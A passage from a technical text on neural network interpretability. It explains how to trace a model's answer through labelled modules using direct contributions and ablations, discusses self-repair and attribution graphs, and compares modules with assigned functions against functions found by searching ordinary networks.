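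Probes have the same problem, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe may be. Sutter and colleagues don't have a general answer for maps either. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Linear maps followed the largest model's own performance more closely during training, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them.

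Designated modules avoid much of this difficulty. The designer chooses the neurons before training and can therefore swap their activations directly, without training a map. Sutter and colleagues had to search for the neurons that gave the best result even in the simplest version of their experiment, which used no learned coordinates. Designated modules remove the need for that search. The translation needs no fitting either, because Geiger and colleagues let the input determine it. They count whatever a group of neurons does on an input with a matching first pair as "the first pair matches".

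The engineer still chooses the procedure and the test inputs, and several procedures can predict the same answers. To limit this freedom, the engineer should write down the modules, the procedure and the expected answers before running any swaps. If the module then fails but passes with a trained map, the engineer should try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy also passes, passing with the map is not evidence that the module does what its label says.

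## Tracing one output through the modules

The tests in the previous section check a module's label over many inputs. Tracing uses the labelled modules to explain a single answer. Take the earlier question about Tom, who sees 12 biscuits in a tin and leaves before Ana eats 5 of them. A model with language, logic, social and world modules in each layer has to say how many Tom expects to find. It answers 7 without writing out any working. The right answer is 12, and an engineer wants to know where the 7 came from. The procedure has five steps:

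1. Record which modules ran on each token in each layer, and with what router weights.
2. Read any intermediate outputs that a person can check, and look for the first wrong one.
3. Compute each module's direct contribution, the amount its own output added to the score of 7 over 12.
4. Ablate or replace the modules with the largest contributions, and measure the scores again.
5. Starting from the module responsible, work backwards to whatever it read, and repeat.

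Step 1 narrows the search less than it seems to. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that an expert can receive a token from the router and still produce an output close to zero. The paper measures an expert's activity as its router weight times the length of its output vector. An expert with a weight of 0.9 and an output of length 0.1 scores 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2 scores 0.6.

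In the invoice system, step 2 might be enough. The biscuit model's modules are divided by domain and pass on unlabelled vectors, so the engineer has to go on to step 3.

### Computing a direct contribution

A transformer predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. The stream is a sum of everything that the modules added to it, so the score splits into a sum as well. For an answer y and a rival y′, module m contributes

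D_m = (o_m · w) / ρ, with w = γ ⊙ (W_y − W_y′).

Here o_m is the total that the module added to the stream at the last position, and W_y and W_y′ are the output layer's vectors for the two answers. The final normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, ρ, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, γ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. All the contributions, including that of the last token's own embedding, add up to the margin (the score of y minus the score of y′), apart from any constant terms in the final layers.

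In a mixture of experts, o_m is the expert's output times its router weight, summed over the layers. If a module returns the whole updated stream, the engineer first subtracts the module's input from it.

The approximation is to treat ρ as a constant, although it depends on every module's output. Suppose o · w is 8.4 for the logic module and 16 for the whole stream, and ρ is 4. The margin is 16 / 4 = 4.0, and logic contributes 8.4 / 4 = 2.1. These figures are exact for this run. Subtracting logic's contribution would leave a margin of 1.9, but removing the module also shortens the stream. If ρ falls to 3.8, the margin is 7.6 / 3.8 = 2.0, even if no other module changes its output.

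A module's direct contribution also covers only its output at the last position. A module that processed the word "leaves" can affect the answer only if an attention head later carries its result to that position, so its direct contribution is zero even if its result was important.

Herbst and colleagues used direct contributions to check labels for individual experts in OLMoE, a mixture of experts with no assigned functions. A language model wrote test sentences from each label, such as "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should run on the second "the" and raise the score of "room". They tested 30 experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or at least among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80 per cent of the time. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer on each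 token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The test also didn't remove the expert, so it can't show whether "room" would still have scored highest without it.

### What the contributions add up to

Suppose the engineer computes the contributions for the biscuit answer, then removes the logic module and recomputes them, keeping ρ the same to simplify the arithmetic.

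| Source | Intact model | Logic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logic | 2.1 | 0 |
| Social | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| World | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Bypass | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Margin of 7 over 12 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The bypass row covers everything that reached the last position without passing through the four modules, such as the token's embedding and the output of any shared layers. The four modules supply 2.8 of the 4.0, or 70 per cent.

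The other 30 per cent could be enough to produce the wrong answer, even though the trace seems fairly complete. If the engineer removes both logic and world and nothing else changes, the margin is 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.3, so the model still answers 7. Nearly all of that margin comes from the unlabelled bypass.

The 70 per cent also depends on what the engineer divides by. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the scores of predicted tokens in 18 models into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net score. At that ratio, a net score of 4.0 is the difference between 32 in favour and 28 against. A contribution of 2.1 is then 52 per cent of the net score but only 3.5 per cent of the total of 60. Adding up whole modules hides much of this cancellation, so percentages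 from traces at different levels of detail aren't comparable.

The logic module's output directly contributed 2.1 to the margin in this run. Removing the module lowers the margin from 4.0 to 3.1, a drop of 0.9. An engineer who wants to know which modules produced the answer needs the 2.1, and one who is thinking of deleting the module to fix the fault needs the 0.9. Deletion wouldn't work for this question, because the network still outputs 7 with a margin of 3.1.

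The difference of 1.2 is the world module's compensation. It makes up 57 per cent of what the logic module had supplied.

### How much real models compensate

Compensation on this scale is realistic. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on another prompt, then compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after the replacement.

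In their examples, removing an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more, while most of the others hardly changed. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the predicted token's score now lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. An earlier hypothesis was that this compensation came from dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

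Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. Models from several families compensated for the removal, but very unevenly. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another. Sometimes the score rose after the removal. An average such as 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to a single answer, and the engineer has to measure the compensation on the answer in question.

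Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to the final normalisation. They chose one head that showed this well and examined the tokens where it contributed most. The stream became shorter in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, and in every case when they set it to zero. Across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. A few neurons accounted for much of the rest, but these differed between prompts.

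All these experiments used layers and heads without assigned functions in ordinary models, so the amount of compensation may differ for designated modules. More compensation seems likely for modules that were regularly switched off during training, like those in GRAM.

### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that compensate for an ablation are already at work in the intact model. They call a part that opposes another one a counterweight, and say that ablating the other part merely releases it. The more usual explanation is that a backup takes over when the original part fails. In the biscuit model, this would mean that the world module started doing extra work once the logic module was removed.

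On this account, the world module's 0.6 consists of 1.8 of its own and −1.2 in response to logic. If λ is the strength of the logic signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when it is gone, then

world's contribution = 1.8 − 1.2λ.

The engineer can test this by halving the logic signal. A counterweight should rise to 1.2, halfway between 0.6 and 1.8, while a backup that switches on only after a serious loss might stay at 0.6.

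Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons by set amounts and measured how much the verdict depended on 81 other parts, mostly single neurons. For 68 of these parts, the dependence changed almost linearly with the signal's strength, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between, with a median error of 9 per cent of each part's range.

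This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but it covers a single task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose the 81 parts because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In a second test, on a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all of them counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because removing a signal shortens the stream, while swapping it for its opposite doesn't always do so.

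The table of contributions looks the same whether world is a counterweight or a backup, but an engineer should interpret the 0.9 differently in each case. If world is a counterweight, it was cancelling 1.2 of logic's 2.1 while the model produced its answer, so 0.9 is a fair measure of logic's net influence in the intact run. If it is a backup, it wasn't cancelling any of logic's output, so 0.9 understates what logic did.

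### Following the path backwards

Measuring direct contributions gives credit to the last module that wrote a piece of information, even if that module only copied it from elsewhere. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a clear case in a model that learns to label items from examples in its prompt. Some attention heads collect the labels, and heads in the last six layers copy that information into the answer's score. When the researchers exchanged the classes, the answer's margin changed by −1.33. A band of late layers accounted for −1.12 of that change, so they get most of the direct credit even though the label information came from earlier layers.

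The engineer therefore has to find out what input the logic module was using. One way is to write a second version of the question in which Tom stays and watches Ana eat, so that 7 is correct. Suppose the logic module contributes 2.1 in both versions, while the social module's contribution rises from −0.3 to 0.9. This would show that the social module's output depends on whether Tom left. In the original question, it pushed the answer towards 12, but too weakly to outweigh the other modules. Correcting the logic module's arithmetic wouldn't help, because 12 − 5 is 7.

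If the logic module's contribution differs between the versions, the engineer can copy the outputs of earlier modules from one run into the other, one at a time, until the difference disappears. The engineer then examines the module whose output removed it.

Checking every earlier module this way takes many runs. Ranking them first by how well their outputs match the vectors for 7 and 12 works poorly in the middle of a network, where activations aren't yet in the form that the output layer reads. Oskin compared what earlier components wrote with what later ones responded to. The correlation was −0.02 when he scored the earlier components' outputs with the output layer's vectors, and 0.28 when he scored both the outputs and the responses in the form that the later component reads. Even 0.28 is low enough that the ranking should only decide which modules to test first.

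### How many routes there are

If a router picks one of four modules in each of 24 layers, a token has 4²⁴ possible routes, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. A trace that records only how many layers each module handled has 2,925 possible results, so each result matches about 100 billion routes on average. If the router picks two of the four modules instead, each layer offers six pairs, which gives 6²⁴ possible routes, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

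A trained model might use only a few of the possible routes through its modules. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, studied this in networks whose modules have no assigned functions and no fixed order. At each step, a router can send a token to any module, including one that has already processed it. Their simplest language model has 36 modules and 22 routing steps, which allows roughly 10³⁴ routes. It predicted text almost as well as a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

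The routes followed a power law, with a route's frequency inversely proportional to its rank (1 being the most common) raised to the power 1.2. The most common route would be about 4,000 times as common as the one ranked 1,000th. If the law held exactly, the top 100 routes would cover about 64 per cent of tokens, but covering 90 per cent would take about 57,000 routes. An engineer could study the common routes in advance, but would often have to trace an answer along a route that nobody had studied.

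An untrained network with random weights also produced a power law, with an exponent of 1, so such a skewed distribution doesn't show that the model has learned a sensible division of labour. The content of the routes is better evidence. The second most common route mostly carried the ends of sentences, and the 64th carried words for human activities. Rare routes were harder to interpret. Even the route ranked 65,536th carried common words, perhaps sent there because of their context.

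The individual modules weren't easy to label either. The first router sent module 9 words about neural networks in one text and "breakfast", "lunch" and "dinner" in another. Cowsik and colleagues see this as grouping words with similar meanings, which is reasonable, but the label "handles similar words" wouldn't help an engineer who found module 9 in a trace.

A route can still reveal a lot about the input. In an image model of the same design, Cowsik and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the picture until its patches followed the same routes as those of a real photograph. When the photograph showed a hummingbird, the model also classified the resulting picture as a hummingbird. A photograph of a bell pepper produced a picture of recognisable peppers in the wrong colour, but the model classified this picture as a spotlight.

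### The same trace in a dense model

In a dense model, the engineer has no labelled modules to start from. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are one way to trace an answer anyway. A graph shows which features of the input and of the model's internal state influenced each other on one prompt. Building one takes several steps:

1. Train transcoders, which imitate the model's feed-forward layers using features that are mostly inactive on any one input.
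2. Run the prompt and record the active features.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. Delete the weak connections, then label and group the features that remain.
5. Change some of those features in the original model to check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For the biscuit question, the graph might include separate features for "12", for subtraction and for a person leaving a room. This is much more detailed than a table with five rows and could show why the model subtracted, but it takes more work. Herbst and colleagues note that training such tools for every layer needs large amounts of data and computation. Someone then has to interpret a new graph for every prompt. In a modular model, the contributions come from a single run and already have labels, though people have to assign and test the modules' functions beforehand.

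Attribution graphs also leave part of the output unexplained. A transcoder never reproduces its layer perfectly, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the build-up of these errors over many layers as a known problem. As a crude illustration, if 24 layers each lost 3 per cent and the losses multiplied, 48 per cent would be left. Researchers usually add the missing part back as an error term so that the calculation matches the model's output. Like the bypass in the biscuit table, these error terms affect the score but have no label. The usual method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model did or didn't attend to "leaves".

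The features' labels need testing too. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders, a related tool, that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

Oskin traces dense models without training a second model. In a 12-layer model with about 46,000 components (single neurons and attention channels), 53 components supplied 90 per cent of a typical prediction. Removing 13 changed the answer, and 8 were enough to produce it when every other component at that position was set to zero. Eight randomly chosen components never produced it in 115 attempts. The last step of a dense model's computation can therefore depend on surprisingly few components. But when Oskin followed predictions all the way back in other models, they drew on 1 to 3 per cent of all components. In a model of this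 size, that would be about 460 to 1,380, too many for a person to check one by one for every answer.

### Inside the logic module

A module-level trace leaves out the computation that produced each contribution. The logic module's contribution of 2.1 is a sum over up to 24 layers with thousands of neurons in each, and it could consist of 20 in favour of 7 and 17.9 against it. Modules as large as MiCRo's experts don't reduce the number of neurons involved.

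A module can make the same contribution through different computations. The logic module might have subtracted 5 from 12, or it might have learned that questions containing "12" and "5" often have the answer 7. To tell which, the engineer can change the numbers to an unusual pair, such as 8,312 and 467. If the module then supports 7,845, it is unlikely to be relying on memorised pairs.

That still wouldn't show how the module subtracts or why it did so here. To find out, the engineer has to apply the methods for dense models to the module, for example by training transcoders for its layers only. This is less work than analyzing all four modules, provided the cause is in the logic module and not in its input.

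## Deciding whether assigned functions add anything over an ordinary network

Assigning functions to modules makes sense only if people can't find those functions well enough in a network trained without assignment. Superposition, in which features share neurons, gives a reason to expect they can't. But some researchers have found functions more clearly separated in ordinary networks than superposition would suggest. If they are right, a designer could train an ordinary network and locate the functions afterwards instead of assigning them.

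### A network that learned to add twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched trained networks for sub-networks that do a single task, such as addition. They used a weight mask, a set of switches that each keep or remove one weight. They froze the weights and trained the switches on the task, with a penalty that favoured removing weights. The remaining sub-network could do the task and had few unnecessary weights.

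In one experiment, small networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle of the network than at its input and output, so the middle had specialised to some degree. A feedforward network left with only its addition weights tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

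The next experiment gave networks four numbers and asked for two sums, a + b and c + d. One adder would have been enough for both. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a recurrent network, which runs for several steps and so has time to use the same adder twice:

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Only those selected for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| All except those selected for a + b | 2 | 100 |
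| Only those selected for c + d | 1 | 100 |
| All except those selected for c + d | 99 | 2 |

Guessing would score 1 per cent, so the network had built two separate adders. It also built two when the researchers showed it only one pair of numbers at a time. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask could in principle create an adder that the network never used. The second and fourth rows make that unlikely here, because removing the selected weights destroyed the network's ability to compute one sum but not the other.

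These networks specialised, but they learned two copies of the same function. A module network avoids this duplication because its program calls the same `count` module wherever it needs a count.

### Shared neurons in large language models

Large language models seem to reuse more. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six ordinary models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Nobody had assigned these domains to any part of the models.

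Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". For every neuron, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the right answer:

contribution = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's changes as the neuron's activation rises. A neuron with an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a gradient of 0.2, gets (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds to plurals but doesn't affect the verb gets 0. This method, called attribution patching, is approximate but covers all the neurons at once.

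For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons the tasks shared by the number kept for either one. Overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. A clustering program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains.

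To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and tampered with them while the model did another. They gave each neuron the value it would have had on the other prompt of the pair. The drops in accuracy are in percentage points, averaged over the six models:

| Domain of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
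|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All the differences except the one for social reasoning were statistically significant. This is strong evidence against the claim that functions can never be located in an ordinary network. Three of the four domains also resemble those that AlKhamissi and colleagues assigned to experts in Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, so a designer who assigns such domains may be imposing a division that training partly produces anyway.

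The neurons don't form modules, though. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23 per cent of their top neurons (for sets of equal size, 2 × 0.129 / 1.129). No fixed set of "formal reasoning neurons" is used in all 20 tasks.

The choice of replacement values also inflated the drops. A value from the other prompt misleads the model, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The researchers also tried other replacements in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B. The drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with misleading values, 8.0 with average values and 6.2 with zeros. The drop within physical reasoning was 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points, respectively. The drops within a domain were still larger than those across domains, but the model kept most of its ability without these neurons. The neurons therefore don't meet the first condition for traceability, that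 no other part performs the function.

The separation also fades as the sets of neurons grow. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Tampering with that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. Each task seems to have a small, fairly specialised group of neurons and a much larger group of weaker contributors that it shares with other tasks.

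Similar prompts could explain part of the pattern. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new scene. Han and colleagues report that similarity in meaning doesn't account for the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, a much weaker model that can't do the reasoning tasks, and found only a split between language and everything else. This makes it less likely that the prompts alone explain the pattern. Rewriting each physical task in several formats would test this more directly.

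### Two functions in the same two neurons

A search can fail simply because it looks for neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to keep track of a motion signal, p, and a colour signal, q. It stores them like this:

neuron 1 = 0.8p − 0.6q

neuron 2 = 0.6p + 0.8q

If p is 5 and q is 10, the neurons have activations of −2 and 11. Each depends on both signals, so an engineer who examines them one at a time would call both of them mixed. But the signals are still fully separate, because rotating the axes recovers them:

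p = 0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 11 = 5

q = −0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 11 = 10

Each signal lies along its own direction in the plane formed by the two neurons. Each direction is a one-dimensional subspace. In a larger network, a subspace can have many dimensions, each a fixed combination of neurons.

Setting neuron 1 to zero changes both signals, because the formulas then give p = 6.6 and q = 8.8. To remove only motion, the engineer sets p to 0, keeps q at 10 and converts back to activations, which gives −6 and 8. This example doesn't involve superposition, because there are as many neurons as signals and both signals can be recovered exactly.

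This idea underlies the result of Saha and colleagues described earlier, in which removing directions gave a double dissociation between two tasks but removing neurons did not. Axes at right angles don't always separate functions, though. In a further experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a cue indicated which to report. Neither sets of neurons nor rotated axes that stayed at right angles separated the two functions. When the researchers allowed other angles, removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and on colour by less than 4 per cent.

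Several controls suggest that this search, though flexible, cannot separate just anything. The learned subspaces for motion and colour averaged 0.261 on the double-dissociation index described earlier, compared with 0.0009 for random subspaces with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for subspaces trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that share a computation. For comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, the best index at any setting was 0.05.

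In the same networks, a standard method found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with a probe, reading information from a direction doesn't show that the network uses it.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. In an image model, Saha and colleagues separated content and artistic style into different subspaces. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. When sets of neurons were used instead of subspaces, the ratio was 1.1. Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters gave a similar result for grammar and meaning. But these tests measured what the subspaces represent, and the researchers didn't remove the grammar subspace to check whether the model's grammar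 got worse.

So mixed neurons alone are a poor reason to assign functions to modules. But to find a subspace, someone still has to name two functions, collect examples that separate them and train the axes.

### Experts that nobody assigned

Standard mixtures of experts are already divided into parts, and Herbst and colleagues argue that these parts are easier to interpret than dense layers. They compared six mixtures with six dense models on 58 concepts, such as adverbs, function calls in code and the denominators of LaTeX fractions. They trained probes to detect each concept from only 1 to 64 neurons. If a probe can detect adverbs from one neuron, the model has something close to an adverb neuron.

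Probes on experts often did nearly as well with a single neuron as with many, while probes on dense layers did poorly with one neuron and improved with more. The gap was wider for models that run a smaller share of their experts on each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did better than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

#### Picking the best of a thousand

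For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the mixtures, and reported the best one. That gives the mixtures many more attempts:

| Model | Type | Probes to choose from, per concept |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture | 256 |
| OLMoE | Mixture | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture | 6,144 |

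The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Each concept had 5,000 examples, of which 1,250 were for testing. Probes on a dense layer are tested on all 1,250, but probes on an OLMoE expert are tested only on those that the router sends to that expert, about 156 on average. If every probe's true accuracy were 80 per cent and their errors were independent, the best of 32 dense probes would score about 82 per cent and the best of 1,024 expert probes about 90. The researchers split the data only into training and test sets, so they presumably chose the best probe by its test score.

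The router could raise the experts' scores even more by changing the balance of the examples. Half the examples were positive and half negative before the researchers removed the tokens that the router had sent elsewhere. If nine-tenths of the tokens that reach an expert are adverbs, a probe that always answers "adverb" has an F1 of 0.95. The same probe scores 0.67 on the balanced data for a dense layer. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples afterwards, some of the best experts may score well because of the router and not because they contain a clean neuron.

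Mixtral, which runs the largest share of its experts per token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that sparse routing separates concepts, but Mixtral also had the fewest experts to choose from. The advantage held across all four groups of concepts, so it may well be partly real. A fair test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

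#### Narrow labels

The same study labelled whole experts automatically. A language model read 20 passages on which an expert had been most active and wrote one sentence describing the expert's role. A second step used that label to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't, with an F1 above 0.8 for most experts. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues patent and legal citations, and a third handles the administrative geography of Iran.

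From such examples, Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow operations rather than cover broad subjects. But they wrote and tested each label using passages drawn from the 40 on which the expert was most active. OLMoE runs 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 of the 2 million in the sample. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can therefore be right about the passages where an expert is most active and wrong about most of the tokens it processes.

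They also measured how strongly each expert's output favours certain groups of words. In the late layers, the score was much higher with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones. They took this as a sign that the experts perform narrow operations, but part of the difference is nearly automatic, because splitting a group can't lower this type of score. For example, an expert that promotes "bee" over "wasp" looks specialised only if the two words are in different groups.

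### The dispute over what experts specialise in

Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject. According to *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reported that they do, while work on Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing follows surface properties, such as which token is being processed. Both sides counted how often the router chose each expert on text with broad labels, such as code or mathematics. This method can't find a division finer than its labels, and it doesn't measure how much each expert contributed.

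Zhuo and colleagues measured contributions instead, in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, which rewrites the layer's output as a small selection from about a million features. The layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the activation of each active feature splits exactly:

activation of feature i = bᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ),

where uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ its router weight, wᵢ the vector that detects feature i, and bᵢ a constant. If a feature for Java import statements has an activation of 4.0, with 2.8 from expert 50, 0.9 from the other experts and 0.3 from the constant, expert 50 is its main source.

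Contributions were much more concentrated than router weights. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions on average, while the largest router weight averaged only 23 per cent. In each of the three layers, between 57 and 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert. However, an expert needs only a 20 per cent share to count as dominant, so a feature can have a single dominant expert and still get most of its activation from others.

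Some experts in layer 30 have clear themes. For expert 50, 86.7 per cent of the sampled features concern Java development, compared with 1.9 per cent for features from the other experts. Another expert covers web pages, a third covers geometry, and a fourth covers arithmetic and polynomials. But expert 72 covers both physical exercise and algorithms. One of its features responds only to the "less than or equal" sign in a binary search. The router most often sends this expert words like "the" and "and", so counting tokens would hardly reveal that it covers algorithms.

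These results suggest that both sides of the dispute were partly right. Of the 128 experts in layer 30, 28 deal with computing and 20 with mathematics and reasoning, but 36 deal with the form of the text, language, or names and identifiers. GPT-5.5 wrote the descriptions of the features, judged their themes, named the experts and sorted them into groups, so its quirks could affect every step. The study covers a single model, and the researchers leave for future work the test of removing an expert to see which features change.

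An engineer tracing answers through such a model would have the same kind of record as with assigned experts, but with many more entries. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 for every token, and someone would first have to label and check all 6,144 experts. The entry for expert 72 would still not show whether it had contributed information about exercise or about algorithms.

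### Comparing a designated module with its best rival

It isn't enough for a designated module to pass its tests, since part of an ordinary network might have passed them too. The papers on assignment often compare their modules with random or arbitrary groups of neurons, which are weak opponents. The work on ordinary networks suggests a harder comparison:

1. Train an ordinary network of the same size on the same data.
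2. Search it for the function, for example with attribution patching, and keep as many neurons as the designated module has.
3. Ablate both sets in the same way and measure the drops on tasks that played no part in the search.
4. Repeat with swapped outputs.

Suppose removing the designated logic module lowers accuracy by 30 points on new logic tasks and 3 on other tasks, while removing the best neurons in the ordinary network lowers it by 26 and 4. Assigning functions has widened the gap between the two drops from 22 points to 27, which may not justify retraining a model. If the ordinary network's drops are instead 8 and 4, the gap has widened from 4 points to 27, which is a real difference. Both networks need the same method in step 3, because the drops depend heavily on the choice of replacement values.

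Assigning functions to modules probably has its largest advantage over an ordinary network when parts are removed by replacing their outputs with zeros or average values. Ordinary training does not favor networks that keep a function in one place or that work well once that function is removed.

### What assignment gives that a search doesn't

A designated module has a known location that stays the same after retraining, so an engineer can start a trace there without searching. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlaps in all six models, but they had to locate the neurons separately in each one, using hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs per task.

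The designer also chooses each module's label, so the label can describe the function someone needs to inspect. Searching an ordinary network finds whatever division the network learned, which may combine topics that no designer would put in one module, such as exercise and binary search.

Most importantly, an assigned label is a prediction that can fail. Suppose a useless group of neurons passes a test 1 per cent of the time. An engineer who searches 1,000 groups for one that passes will find about ten useless ones, while a single designated module that is useless has only a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the engineer retests the ten on new examples, about 0.1 will remain on average. Assigning the function in advance therefore saves roughly one extra set of test examples, if luck is the only problem. If every example uses the same template, a group that responds to the template will pass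 each time.

Searching has advantages too. It works on an existing model, which is often the only option for someone judging a model that another company trained. It leaves the model's abilities unchanged, and it can reveal functions that a designer would have left off the list. For example, 21 experts in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B deal with punctuation, document structure and similar matters, which few designers listing subjects would think of.

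### When to assign and when to search

Assigning a function to a module is the better choice when people need to check a step's output on every answer, such as the amounts read from an invoice. Finding the neurons in an ordinary network that matter for reading amounts doesn't make their activations readable as amounts. Assignment is also better for an ability that someone may want to remove later, because a search of an ordinary network may find only one of several places that hold it.

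Assigning functions to modules is also worthwhile when engineers expect to trace many answers through the same network, because they can reuse labels they have tested once. For a few puzzling answers from an existing model, searching that model for the computations behind them takes less work.

Han and colleagues' results weaken the case for assigning functions to modules in broad domains such as language or formal reasoning. A designer who only wants to know roughly which kind of processing an answer relied on should first search an ordinary model for neurons specific to the relevant domains. If those neurons are distinct enough, a modular network may be unnecessary. Assigning functions might still add something for social reasoning, which gave the weakest result in that study.

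Few networks need an assigned function for every part, so a designer can assign only the one or two functions that someone will inspect or remove. The rest can be trained in the ordinary way and searched when an answer depends on it. Searching a small trial network first helps the designer decide which functions to assign. If two functions keep sharing neurons and no rotation of the axes separates them, they probably share a computation, and the designer should consider giving that computation its own module.
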